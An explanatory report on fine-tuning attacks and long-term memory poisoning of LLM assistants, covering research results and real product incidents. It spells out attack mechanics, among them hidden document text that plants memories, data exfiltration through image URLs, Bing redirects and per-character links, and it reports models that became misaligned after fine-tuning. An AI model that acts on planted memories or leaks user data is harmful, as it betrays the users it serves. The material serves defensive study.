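Fine-tuning a model to behave badly on one narrow task can also change its behaviour in unrelated areas. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile to people or to the user's interests. In some, it claimed that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

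Two control models showed no such effect. One was trained on secure code, and the other on the same flawed code but with the user asking for it, for example to teach a class on computer security. Flawed code alone therefore can't explain the result. The most likely explanation is that the model learned a more general pattern from the examples, in which an assistant harms a user who trusts it.

The researchers also compared this model with one trained to comply with harmful requests. The model trained on flawed code still refused most harmful requests but gave more misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Emergent misalignment and loss of refusals are therefore separate problems, and a company that tests only for refusals could miss emergent misalignment. As with other backdoors, the misalignment can also appear only when a prompt contains a trigger.

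In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with other data, fine-tuning open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) linked the effect to internal patterns that are also active when a model imitates morally questionable characters. Fine-tuning the misaligned models on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour.

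### Preparing the model before fine-tuning

Before any customer uploads data, a provider can try to make safety training harder to undo. Vaccine (2024) disturbs the model's internal values during safety training so that it learns to refuse even when those values shift. Booster (2025) simulates a step of harmful fine-tuning and penalises the model if that step makes harmful answers much more likely. The provider does this preparation only once, but has to choose its strength without knowing how customers will fine-tune the model.

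Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, combine preparation with a change to fine-tuning itself. During safety training, their method minimises

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda_t\, L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) + \lambda_r\, L_{\text{refusal}}(\theta_{\text{pert}})$$

The constants $\lambda_t$ and $\lambda_r$ set the weight of the second and third terms, and the method recalculates $\lambda_t$ at each step. The first term is ordinary safety training. The second is

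$$L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\lVert \phi-\theta\rVert \le \rho} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi)$$

where $L_{\text{harm}}$ is high when the model finds harmful answers unlikely. The minimum is the lowest value that someone could reach by moving the weights a distance of at most $\rho$. If the difference is small, a short burst of harmful training achieves little. The third term takes the weights after one simulated harmful step, $\theta_{\text{pert}}$, and trains the model to refuse even from there.

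When a customer's data arrives, Antibody gives each example $(x_i, y_i)$ in a batch a score and a weight:

$$r_i = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

The score compares the probabilities the model assigns to the customer's answer $y_i$ and to a standard refusal $y_{\text{ref}}$. The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the scores affect the weights. Suppose a batch has three harmless examples, each with a score of 2, and a harmful one with a score of −2. With $\tau = 1$, the harmful example gets a weight of 0.6% instead of the 25% it would have in ordinary training.

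In effect, the model's own safety training determines which examples to ignore. This depends on the safety training surviving, which is why the third term matters. This approach could also cause trouble for customers with legitimate but sensitive data, such as a security company training a model to analyse malware, because the model might refuse many of their examples.

Nguyen and colleagues tested Antibody on Llama-2-7B. In the default test, 200 of 1,000 training examples were harmful. Each cell of the table lists the percentage of harmful answers to 699 malicious prompts, followed by the score on the customer's task.

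| Method | Sentiment of reviews | News topics | School maths | General instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.3 / 92.7 | 34.6 / 85.4 | 23.9 / 10.9 | 39.5 / 61.4 | 33.6 / 62.6 |
| Vaccine | 44.2 / 91.7 | 39.7 / 82.4 | 23.6 / 11.7 | 55.9 / 54.3 | 40.9 / 60.0 |
| Lisa | 22.9 / 92.5 | 20.9 / 84.5 | 5.9 / 9.2 | 11.4 / 57.6 | 15.3 / 61.0 |
| Booster | 14.3 / 92.6 | 15.9 / 86.7 | 9.1 / 16.3 | 36.9 / 65.2 | 19.0 / 65.2 |
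| Antibody | 1.5 / 93.6 | 1.2 / 87.3 | 1.2 / 15.1 | 24.2 / 58.1 | 7.0 / 63.5 |

During fine-tuning, Lisa alternates between training on the customer's data and on safety examples, and limits how far the weights can move. Vaccine did worse than no defence on three of the four tasks.

Each part of Antibody contributed to its result on maths. The sharpness term reduced harmful answers from 23.9% to 13.0%, the weighting to 4.4%, and the refusal term to 1.2%. The method also kept harmful answers below 1% on two newer models, Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B, in the same maths test.

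The defence worked less well on general instructions. Nearly a quarter of the answers to malicious prompts were harmful, about twice as many as with Lisa, and the task score was lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. This was a single run with 100 passes through the data, compared with 20 for the other tasks, so the extra training may have weakened the defence. General instructions also resemble harmful requests more than maths problems do, so a model that learns to follow them may more easily follow harmful ones too. If so, the law firm would be at greater risk, because its data consists of instructions and long written answers.

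Antibody was also sensitive to the learning rate, and harmful answers began to increase markedly at ten times the rate used in the main tests. A hosted provider can enforce a low rate, but someone with their own copy of the weights can choose any rate.

### Constraining and screening the training

During fine-tuning, a provider can mix safety examples into the customer's data, restrict which weights may change or stop training early. SaLoRA, one of the methods Li and colleagues tested, keeps the adapter's changes away from directions that matter for safety. After fine-tuning on harmless data, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's refusal rate was 99% with SaLoRA and 95% with ordinary LoRA. When 250 of the 5,000 training examples were harmful, the rate was 16% with SaLoRA and 4% with ordinary LoRA. SaLoRA may help an honest customer avoid weakening the model's safety training by accident, but it is little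 use against someone who uploads harmful examples on purpose.

Lisa's results varied widely between studies. Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to classify the sentiment of film reviews, with 200 harmful examples among 2,000. Lisa reduced harmful answers only from 89% to 78.5%. In Nguyen and colleagues' version of the task, only 22.9% of answers were harmful with Lisa, even though the training data had twice the share of harmful examples. The two groups used different models and training budgets. A provider should therefore test a defence on its own service before relying on a published figure.

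Screening training data for harmful content is useful but insufficient by itself.

### Repairing and testing afterwards

Some methods repair a model after fine-tuning. Safe LoRA adjusts the parts of an adapter that deviate most from the direction of the original safety training. Antidote deletes weights it identifies as harmful. A provider that can edit the weights can apply either method without knowing what went wrong.

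Li and colleagues' tests against attacks from other stages, where defences rarely worked, included these results:

| Defence | Attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Antidote | Triggered loss of refusals, planted during fine-tuning | Success rate fell from 84% to 44% on one model, but rose from 64% to 98% on another |
| Safe LoRA | The same type of attack | Success rate fell on four of five models, by 8 to 26 percentage points |
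| Safe LoRA | Backdoored adapter merged with a useful one | Success rate fell by at most 4 points and stayed at 87% or higher |
| Vaccine and two other preparation methods | Backdoor in the layer that converts tokens to numbers | Success rate stayed at 98% to 100% |

Antidote backfired on a version of Llama-3.2-3B that had no safety training. After the attempted repair, the model also complied with 88% of harmful requests that had no trigger, up from 4%. The method may have deleted weights that the model needed for its normal behaviour.

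Because a repair can make a model worse, the model needs testing after the repair as well as after training. A useful test compares the customised model with the original on the same harmful requests. It should check the content of the answers, since a program that only searches for "I'm sorry" will count an apology followed by full instructions as a refusal. It should also include ordinary open-ended questions to catch emergent misalignment.

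### Hosted models and public weights

Developers who publish a model's weights can only defend it before release. Kuo and colleagues tested five such defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After a fine-tuning attack, the undefended model gave harmful answers to 76.6% of requests. The best single defence, TAR, simulates harmful fine-tuning during safety training and reduced the rate to 50.4%. With the other four, which included Vaccine and Booster, the rate was between 56.8% and 75.8%. Adding Kuo and colleagues' own method to TAR lowered it to 43.0%.

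Attackers may not need to fine-tune the model. Attacks without further training raised the share of harmful requests answered from 5% to 26% for the model protected by TAR, and from 2% to 73% for the one protected by SEAM, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. These figures count a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack worked. A single variant chosen in advance got answers to 6% of requests with TAR and 58% with SEAM. TAR may be weaker than these figures suggest, because the paper reports both 33% and 77% for what appears to be the same test on another set of requests.

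TAR also made the model much less capable. It scored 47.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing would score 25%, while the undefended model scored 68.0%. Few developers would accept that loss for a defence that still lets half of the harmful requests through.

A hosted provider has more options:

| Control | Hosted service | Public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the model in advance | Yes | Yes, but attackers can experiment on their own copy |
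| Screen the training data | Yes | No |
| Limit the learning rate or add safety examples | Yes | No |
| Test the customised model before use | Yes | Only if the person who trained it chooses to |
| Filter requests and answers | Yes | Users can leave the filter out |
| Withdraw an unsafe version | Yes | Existing copies keep working |

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) warned that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. This is true of the model's refusals, which a customer can weaken without seeing the weights. But the provider can still withhold the fine-tuned model or stop offering fine-tuning, as OpenAI is doing with its self-serve jobs.

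These controls reduce privacy, because the provider has to be able to read the law firm's contracts to screen them, or its assistant's answers to check them. Confidential computing would keep the contracts private, but it would also hide a harmful dataset from the provider unless the screening software runs inside the protected machine.

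## How false entries enter memory and act later

An attacker can also plant a false entry in the assistant's persistent memory without changing its weights. Suppose a lawyer at the firm asks the assistant to summarise a draft contract from the other side. The draft contains hidden text claiming that she likes copies of her finished documents sent to a certain email address. The assistant writes the summary and saves the supposed preference to memory. Two weeks later, she asks it to email a settlement offer to her client, and it sends the attacker a copy as well. By then the draft is no longer in the model's input, and the attacker has done nothing since writing it.

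### Three steps from a document to an action

The attack has to get through three steps. The assistant or its memory software must write the false entry, a later session must retrieve it, and the model must then use it. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, express this as

$$M' = M \cup W(U, M), \qquad y = G\big(U', R(U', M')\big)$$

In the first session, the input $U$ contains the lawyer's request and the draft. The function $W$ selects what to save, updating the memory from $M$ to $M'$. In the later session, $R$ selects the entries relevant to the new request $U'$, and the model $G$ produces the answer $y$. The draft appears only in $U$, so it can affect $y$ only through what $W$ saved.

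Any of the three steps can fail. At the first step, the model may recognise the hidden text as an instruction from someone other than the user and refuse to save it, or may not rate it as worth saving. At the second step, other entries may match the new request better, and many systems pass only the best few matches to the model. Some designs have no such filter; Pulipaka and colleagues, for example, describe ChatGPT as placing every saved memory in the model's input. At the third step, the model may ignore the entry as irrelevant or give more weight to the user's current request.

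Memory software often summarises or rewrites text before storing it. A malicious instruction can survive this step because a good summary keeps the meaning of a text, and the harm in this attack comes from the meaning. A long hidden passage could become "Send copies of finished documents to this address", and the assistant would still behave as the attacker intended. Summarising can even help the attacker by removing strange wording and any mention of the source, so the note reads as if the lawyer had dictated it. Dash and colleagues found that the prompts agents use to condense a long session typically don't require the model to separate trusted from untrusted text. An attacker can also repeat a claim throughout a document, because the model may treat repetition as a sign of importance when selecting what to keep.

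Memory software can stop some attacks by rewriting text before storing it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemPoison* that a backdoor that depends on an exact trigger phrase can fail if the software paraphrases the phrase or stores it separately from the instruction it was meant to activate. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four published attacks on four memory programs. Later requests retrieved the attacker's text 93.1% of the time when it was put straight into memory, and 77.9% of the time when the memory software processed it first.

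In the same tests, rewording the text to make it easier to retrieve lowered the share of attempts that reached memory from 59.4% to 47.3%. Zang and colleagues then adjusted the text for all three steps together, which raised the rate of harmful use by 19.1 percentage points over the best earlier attack. A memory program that resists attacks designed for one step may therefore do worse against an attacker who has tested the whole sequence on a private copy.

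### Why one false entry can be enough

Suppose the probability of writing the entry is 0.95, the probability that a later session retrieves it is 0.5, and the probability that the model acts on it once retrieved is 0.6. These are illustrative numbers, not measurements. The chance of harm in one later session is

$$0.95 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.285$$

or 28.5%. If nothing happens in that session, the entry stays in memory and the attacker gets another chance in the next one. With $w$, $r$ and $u$ for the three probabilities, the chance of at least one harmful action in $n$ relevant sessions is

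$$P_n = w\,\big[1-(1-ru)^n\big]$$

For ten sessions, this is $0.95 \times (1 - 0.7^{10})$, or about 92%. The 0.95 stays outside the brackets because the software writes the entry only once. If that write fails, more sessions don't help, so the probability can't exceed 95%.

The formula assumes that, once the entry is in memory, the outcome of each session is independent of the others. But real sessions are often alike. If the lawyer words her requests similarly each time and the software misses the entry once, it will probably keep missing it. In the extreme case where all ten sessions turn out the same way, the chance of harm stays at 28.5%. The formula also assumes that nobody finds and deletes the entry in the meantime.

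### What the attacker can reach

The most demanding attack requires direct access to the memory store. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker can add a few records to the store of an agent that retrieves past cases by embedding similarity. The attacker searches for a trigger phrase that moves any request containing it into a separate region of the embedding space, far from ordinary requests. The false records contain the same phrase, so they lie in that region too and become the nearest matches for requests with the trigger. Requests without it still retrieve legitimate records.

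Chen and colleagues tested this attack on agents for driving, answering questions and handling health records. With less than 0.1% of the records poisoned, requests containing the trigger retrieved false records 82% of the time, and the full attack succeeded 63% of the time. Performance on ordinary requests fell by less than 1%. The abstract gives a success rate of more than 80%, which is closer to the retrieval rate than to the full attack's success rate.

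An outsider could rarely write to the law firm's store directly. Chen and colleagues consider such write access realistic when an agent relies on an unverified source such as Wikipedia, or when another company hosts the store. The attacker also has to get the trigger into a user's request, for example by hiding it in a document the user later gives the agent.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MINJA, an attack carried out by an ordinary user of an agent whose memory is shared among all users. Suppose the attacker asks about patient A and adds a plausible claim that A's data is now stored under patient B. The agent reasons from that claim and saves its reasoning as an example for later requests. The attacker repeats this with shorter versions of the claim until the agent makes the substitution without being told to.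 When a doctor later asks for A's prescription, the agent may retrieve these examples and look up B's instead.

Dong and colleagues tested agents for health records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions, all running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. On average, the agents produced the false reasoning for 98.2% of the attacker's own requests, which the researchers counted as successful injections, and for 76.8% of other users' later requests about the same person or item. The rate for other users' requests ranged from 57.0% for patient records to 98.9% for shopping with GPT-4o.

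This attack needs a shared memory, such as that of Anthropic's Claude Tag, which *MemPoison* describes as a single agent that serves all members of a Slack channel and builds up memory for the whole channel. The law firm would be exposed if it used such an agent in a channel that included clients or outside contractors. Dong and colleagues cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example of shared memory, but that setting concerns training and does not place one user's saved notes in another user's sessions.

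The hidden text in the lawyer's draft is an example of what Pulipaka and colleagues call sleeper memory poisoning. The attacker controls only some outside content that the assistant reads, such as a document, web page, email or code repository. They can't read or write the memory, use the assistant or take part in later sessions.

To test this, the researchers combined documents from 15 kinds of source, including legal filings and patents, with false memories that an attacker might want to plant. In 500 of the 700 test cases, the false memory was meant to change the assistant's answers, for example by making it favour a brand. In the other 200, it was meant to change what an agent did with its tools. One language model repeatedly revised a reusable attack text while another explained why earlier versions had failed.

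The researchers tested retrieval and use separately, in new sessions without the original document. The table shows results for three of the six models. Each cell gives the rate of changed answers, then the rate of changed actions.

| Step | GPT-5.5 | Kimi-K2.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written, when the assistant manages its own memory | 99.8% / 91.5% | 95.0% / 81.0% | 64.2% / 6.5% |
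| Written, when a separate program does | 75.0% / 46.5% | 78.8% / 65.0% | 13.6% / 5.5% |
| Retrieved for a related request | 92% / 96% | 91% / 95% | 91% / 94% |
| Used once retrieved, related request | 54% / 79% | 78% / 82% | 69% / 60% |
| Retrieved for an unrelated request | 6% / 13% | 8% / 18% | 6% / 14% |
| Used once retrieved, unrelated request | 0% / 13% | 5% / 12% | 2% / 6% |

GPT-5.5 saved almost every false memory about answers but followed only about half of those that a related request retrieved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saved false memories about actions, but when one was already stored and a related request retrieved it, the model acted on it 60% of the time. A model that rarely saves false memories may therefore still rely too much on those already stored. Across all six models, false memories about actions were followed 60–89% of the time when a related request retrieved them.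 The paper's introduction mistakenly presents this range as a retrieval rate.

When Pulipaka and colleagues combined all three steps, related requests led to the attacker's intended answers in 41.0–73.9% of cases, depending on the model, and to the intended actions in 3.0–66.0%. For unrelated requests, the rates were at most 1% for answers and 5% for actions. An attacker who knows roughly what the victim will ask about therefore has a much better chance of success than one who doesn't.

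These rates depend on the whole product as much as on the model. GPT-5.5 saved fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and memory tools the way Claude or Gemini does. The wording of the attack mattered even more. An older method, which puts the false memory in a fake user review, changed GPT-5.5's answers only 4.2% of the time, compared with 62.8% for Kimi-K2.6.

The researchers also tried attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did so in 22 of 25. The attacks therefore work outside the laboratory, but the researchers chose ones that had already succeeded, so these rates don't show how often a new attempt would work.

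The three attacks need different kinds of access:

| Attack | What the attacker can do | What has to happen later | False entries written | Harmful result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Add records to the store | A user's request contains the trigger | Assumed | 63% |
| MINJA | Send ordinary requests to an agent with shared memory | Another user asks about the chosen person or item | 98.2% | 76.8% |
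| Sleeper poisoning | Control something the assistant reads | The user makes a related request | 5.5–99.8% | 3.0–73.9% |

The percentages come from different agents and tasks, so they don't show which attack is most effective. Sleeper poisoning is the most practical attack against a private assistant, because the attacker only has to get the user to open a document.

### What "attack success" measures

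Researchers define "attack success rate" differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. Dash and colleagues use it for the share of attempts that put a false entry in memory, even if the entry never affects anything. Dong and colleagues use it for the share of later requests in which the agent repeats the false reasoning. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the share of attacks in which the agent obeys the malicious text immediately, before memory plays any part.

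MPBench, a test set built by Dash and colleagues, shows why how often attacks write false entries to memory should be measured separately from how often those entries cause harm. It contains 3,240 attack cases across tasks such as email, web browsing and running code. After each attack, a language model checked whether the memory held the false instruction. The agent then received a related request in a new session, and the model judged whether the agent's response followed the instruction. Both agents in the study, OpenClaw and Hermes, ran on GPT-OSS-120B.

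These agents can write to memory when they obey an explicit request to remember something, follow a standing rule to save useful information, condense a long session, or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. OpenClaw cannot do the last of these. The table groups the attacks by what the attacker plants.

| What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: used if written | Hermes: written | Hermes: used if written |
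|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| An instruction that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| A claim repeated until the agent condenses the session | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| A false fact with no instruction | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| A false record of a past task | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
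| A harmful step in a reusable procedure | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% |

On OpenClaw, the instruction that waits for the user's agreement reached memory almost four times as often as the plain instruction. But multiplying the two rates in each row gives a similar chance of harm, about 9% compared with 8%. A team that measured only how often instructions reached memory would think the first attack was far more dangerous.

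Hermes did worse mainly because of how its memory works. It saves information more readily, and it loads its stored memory into the model's input at the start of each session, so a false entry reaches the model without a search. OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the agent decides to search for it. The features that make Hermes better at remembering a user's preferences also make it easier to poison. Hermes can also revise its saved procedures after using them, and it treats a step that ran without errors as sound. A harmful step can therefore become more entrenched each time the agent repeats it.

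The tests artificially favoured the attacker by always making the later request related to the false entry. But in the email, Slack and web tests, the malicious text was labelled as untrusted outside data, a warning that a real agent might not get. Results for other models could differ considerably.

### How different memory programs treat the same text

Yang and colleagues used MemoryDojo to compare five memory programs over longer periods of use. It consists of 155 sequences of sessions in which an agent handles office work, travel, banking or Slack messages. In the main tests, malicious text appears once, in something the agent reads during the first session. The agent then continues with ordinary tasks while its memory keeps changing. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on sequences that stay within one type of work, before the researchers adapted the malicious text to each memory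 program.

| Memory program | Written | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later sessions with a harmful action | Sequences with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

Four of the programs stored the malicious text almost every time, yet the resulting harm varied widely. Graphiti, for example, keeps a full record of each session but answers searches with short facts about how people and things are related. In one banking case, it stored the malicious text word for word but left it out of the facts it returned. The writing and retrieval figures also include entries that kept only part of the attacker's meaning, some of which may have been too incomplete to do harm.

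The last two columns allow a rough check of the independence assumption. Each sequence had an average of 7.6 sessions after the attack. If Letta's 15.3% rate applied independently to each session, up to about 72% of sequences would have had at least one harmful action. Only 16.7% did, so the harm was concentrated in a few sequences that repeatedly went wrong. For A-MEM, the same calculation gives up to 83%, compared with 45.7% in the tests. The 92% in the earlier example is therefore probably too high for real sessions, even if its three starting probabilities are right.

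A false entry can cause repeated harm partly because it can multiply. When an agent retrieves the entry and acts on it, the memory program may save a record of the session that also contains the attacker's instruction. In a later session, the agent may retrieve both and treat the instruction as established practice. Yang and colleagues saw this in all five programs. In A-MEM, about 40% of the sessions in which the agent retrieved malicious text included at least one such copy, and the figure rose to 63% after the researchers improved the attack. Deleting the original entry may therefore not stop the harm.

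A language model improved the attack by revising the malicious text based on how each memory program handled earlier versions. The share of sequences with at least one harmful action rose from 45.7% to 71.0% for A-MEM and from 16.7% to 50.5% for Letta. A-MEM stored and retrieved the text about as often as before, but the agent followed it about twice as often after retrieving it. Testing a memory program only against a simple attack can therefore overstate its safety.

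### Competition from legitimate memories

A new memory store is easy to poison because it holds few legitimate entries that could match a request better than the false ones. In Dong and colleagues' main tests, the health-records agent started with four legitimate records, and the other agents started with none. The attacker usually sent 15 requests for each target, and these were mixed with 30 or 50 legitimate requests on other subjects.

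Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, called these conditions idealised and repeated the attack on a health-records agent with different starting memories. The attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when the memory started empty. When they added six legitimate entries, two of them about the same patient, the rates fell to 6.67% and 0%.

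The two models resisted in different ways. With GPT-4o-mini, the rate of successful injection fell from 100% to 26.67%. With Llama it stayed at 99.95%, but the model didn't follow the false instruction later, probably because the honest examples showed it the right way to answer. A test that measured only injection would have found no improvement for Llama.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the agent retrieved more entries. In a similar test with four malicious requests instead of two, the success rate on GPT-4o-mini was 6% with three retrieved entries, 20% with five, and 38% with ten. On Llama, the rates were 0%, 13.33%, and 27.27%. Retrieving more memories can make an assistant better informed, but it also leaves room for lower-ranked entries, including false ones.

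Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system, with perhaps millions of records, would be much harder to attack. That is plausible, but their experiment can't establish it. It covered one pair of patients and at most four malicious requests. It matched requests to memories by counting the letters that differ, whereas Dong and colleagues compared embeddings, which represent meaning. The number of honest entries about the same patient may matter more than the total size of the store. A newly admitted patient could have almost none, even in a hospital with millions of records.

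When Dong and colleagues raised the number of honest requests from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of hospital records, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on another, and it hardly changed on the shopping tasks. They suggest that it fell more on the first set because the requests there were short and similar from patient to patient, which made the false records harder to retrieve. The attack also succeeded less often when the memory already held false records about another target. Its success rate then fell from 50% to 30% in one test and from 86.7% to 70% in another.

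Routine memory maintenance can stop some attacks before false entries compete with genuine ones. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an earlier attack that worked only if the agent stored the same text hundreds of times. A memory program that removes duplicates would have stopped it.

MemoryDojo contains the largest test of a well-filled memory. In 31 sequences that mixed all four types of work, Yang and colleagues first loaded the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations (roughly 500 messages). Most programs still stored the malicious text about as often as they had without those conversations, but all five retrieved it less. Letta's retrieval rate fell from 55.66% to 7.94%, and the agent that used it took no harmful actions in later sessions. With Memora, only 5.3% of later sessions contained a harmful action, but the sequences averaged about 22 sessions, and 45.2% of runs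 included at least one harmful action.

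## Memory attacks found in products

The memory programs in these tests did not change between attacks, but a vendor can change a live product as soon as someone reports a flaw. For live products, it therefore matters what the vendor fixed and what an attacker could still do afterwards.

### SpAIware: a saved memory that copied every chat

In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger planted a false memory in ChatGPT that made it send the user's later conversations to an outside server. He describes the attack in *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. The attack began when a user of the ChatGPT macOS app asked it to read a web page or document containing hidden instructions. ChatGPT followed the instructions and saved a memory, which then entered the model's input in every new chat.

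The attack sent the stolen text out through image requests. When an answer includes an image from another website, the app requests it from that site, and the address in the request can carry extra text. The saved instruction made ChatGPT put the user's messages and its own replies into the address of an invisible image, so the user saw only a normal answer.

Rehberger had reported the image trick to OpenAI in April 2023, before ChatGPT had a memory. The trick could then leak only the conversation in which ChatGPT had read the malicious text. The memory extended the leak to conversations the user started later. The attacker didn't have to guess what those would be about, because the instruction applied to every message.

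OpenAI handled the image trick and the false memory separately. In December 2023 it began checking whether a link or image was safe to display, but only in the web version of ChatGPT. The check ran in the app itself, so each new app needed its own, and the macOS and Android apps came out in 2024 without one. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that a website could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. He sent a demonstration of the whole attack in June, and OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September with version 1.2024.247.

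That fix restricted how data could leave ChatGPT, but it didn't change the chances of a false memory being saved or retrieved. Rehberger says a website or document could still make ChatGPT save whatever an attacker wanted. A planted memory could still make ChatGPT give false information or recommend a scam. Rehberger also warned that the check on links let some information through.

Both halves of the attack worked again a year later. In November 2025, *HackedGPT*, a report by the security vendor Tenable, described seven flaws and techniques the company had found in ChatGPT. By then ChatGPT handed much of its web browsing to a second model, which Tenable calls SearchGPT. SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories, which was meant to keep malicious pages away from private data. But ChatGPT read SearchGPT's answers as part of the conversation, so a page could make SearchGPT write an instruction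 that ChatGPT then followed, including one to save a memory.

Tenable used Microsoft's search engine, Bing, as the exit route because OpenAI's check always trusted it. Bing's search results are links that pass through Bing's site before reaching their destination, so the check approved them wherever they led. Tenable demonstrated the memory attack on GPT-4o and reported that several of its findings also applied to GPT-5. It worked with OpenAI to fix some of the flaws.

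### ZombieAgent: memory combined with connected services

ChatGPT can also connect to services such as Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub, which gives an attacker more to steal and more places to hide instructions. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published around January 2026, describes several attacks that use these connections. Radware sells security products, and it advertised a webinar and a beta programme alongside the findings.

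OpenAI had already tried to separate memory from connected services. Once ChatGPT had used a connected service in a chat, it couldn't use its memory in that chat. It also wouldn't open an attacker's links if they came from memory. However, it could still read its memory first and then use a connected service.

Radware's attack started with a file that the victim shared with ChatGPT. Instructions in the file made ChatGPT save two rules to memory. The first was to look for an email with a certain subject line whenever the user sent a message, and follow the instructions in it. The second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. OpenAI's ban on opening links from memory didn't apply because the attacker's links were in the email.

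OpenAI had another rule that ChatGPT could open a link only exactly as given, which stopped it from adding stolen text to the address. Radware got around this by supplying a separate link for each letter and digit, which ChatGPT opened in an order that spelled out the secret. The rule didn't restrict which link ChatGPT chose, and each choice among 36 links carries about five bits of information ($\log_2 36 \approx 5.2$). The requests came from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its own network would probably not have detected the theft.

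Memory made the attack on ChatGPT persistent. After one shared file, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before answering each message, even in new chats. A single theft didn't require memory, because the attacker could send one malicious email and wait for the victim to ask ChatGPT to do something in Gmail. Radware also changed a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice without any data leaving the account. Much of the alarm about the research came from another attack that didn't depend on memory, in which a malicious email makes ChatGPT collect addresses from the victim's inbox and the attacker's server then sends the email to those addresses.

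Radware reported the flaws on 26 September 2025. Four days later Bugcrowd, the company that received the report for OpenAI, confirmed that it could reproduce them. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December, before Radware published the attack. These dates come from Radware's own timeline, which also gives a 100% success rate but not the number of attempts.

The timeline doesn't specify what OpenAI changed, and the fix may have covered only some of the steps. It evidently did not prevent all false memories, since Pulipaka and colleagues later planted some in ChatGPT through the public website.

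New ways for attackers to get data out of AI products have also continued to appear. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode restricts outgoing connections and switches off features such as live connections to other services. InfoCom's *Ευπάθεια στο ChatGPT επέτρεπε παράκαμψη του lockdown mode και πιθανή υποκλοπή δεδομένων* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Check Point bypassed it through a flaw in how ChatGPT previews web code. In the desktop app, a malicious customised version of ChatGPT could then send the user's messages to an attacker without the user clicking anything. OpenAI told Check Point on 18 September 2026 that it had removed the permissions behind the flaw. The attack did not involve memory, and Check Point did not document any mass theft of real conversations.

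Such flaws matter for memory because a planted entry can remain after the exit route it first used is closed. With a rule like Radware's, which sends ChatGPT to an email for its instructions, an attacker could in principle switch to a new route by sending a new email, without planting a second memory.

### Promotional notes behind "Summarize with AI" buttons

In February 2026 Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were trying to plant memories in people's AI assistants, a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. They do this through "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites and sometimes through links in emails. Clicking one opens the reader's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

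One click may be enough, since Tenable found that ChatGPT submitted pre-filled requests automatically. The instruction also arrives as the user's own message, so an assistant trained to ignore commands inside web pages may still follow it.

Memory allows the request to distort later answers as well as the current summary. A reader who clicks a button on a financial blog might ask a general question about investments weeks later and get that blog's advice. Microsoft describes several hypothetical outcomes of this kind, including a company that signs a large contract with a recommended supplier.

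Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic. They found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. One of the companies sold security products. Most of the published examples were meant to make the assistant remember the company as a source, and the most aggressive to make it store a whole advertisement, including a list of the product's features.

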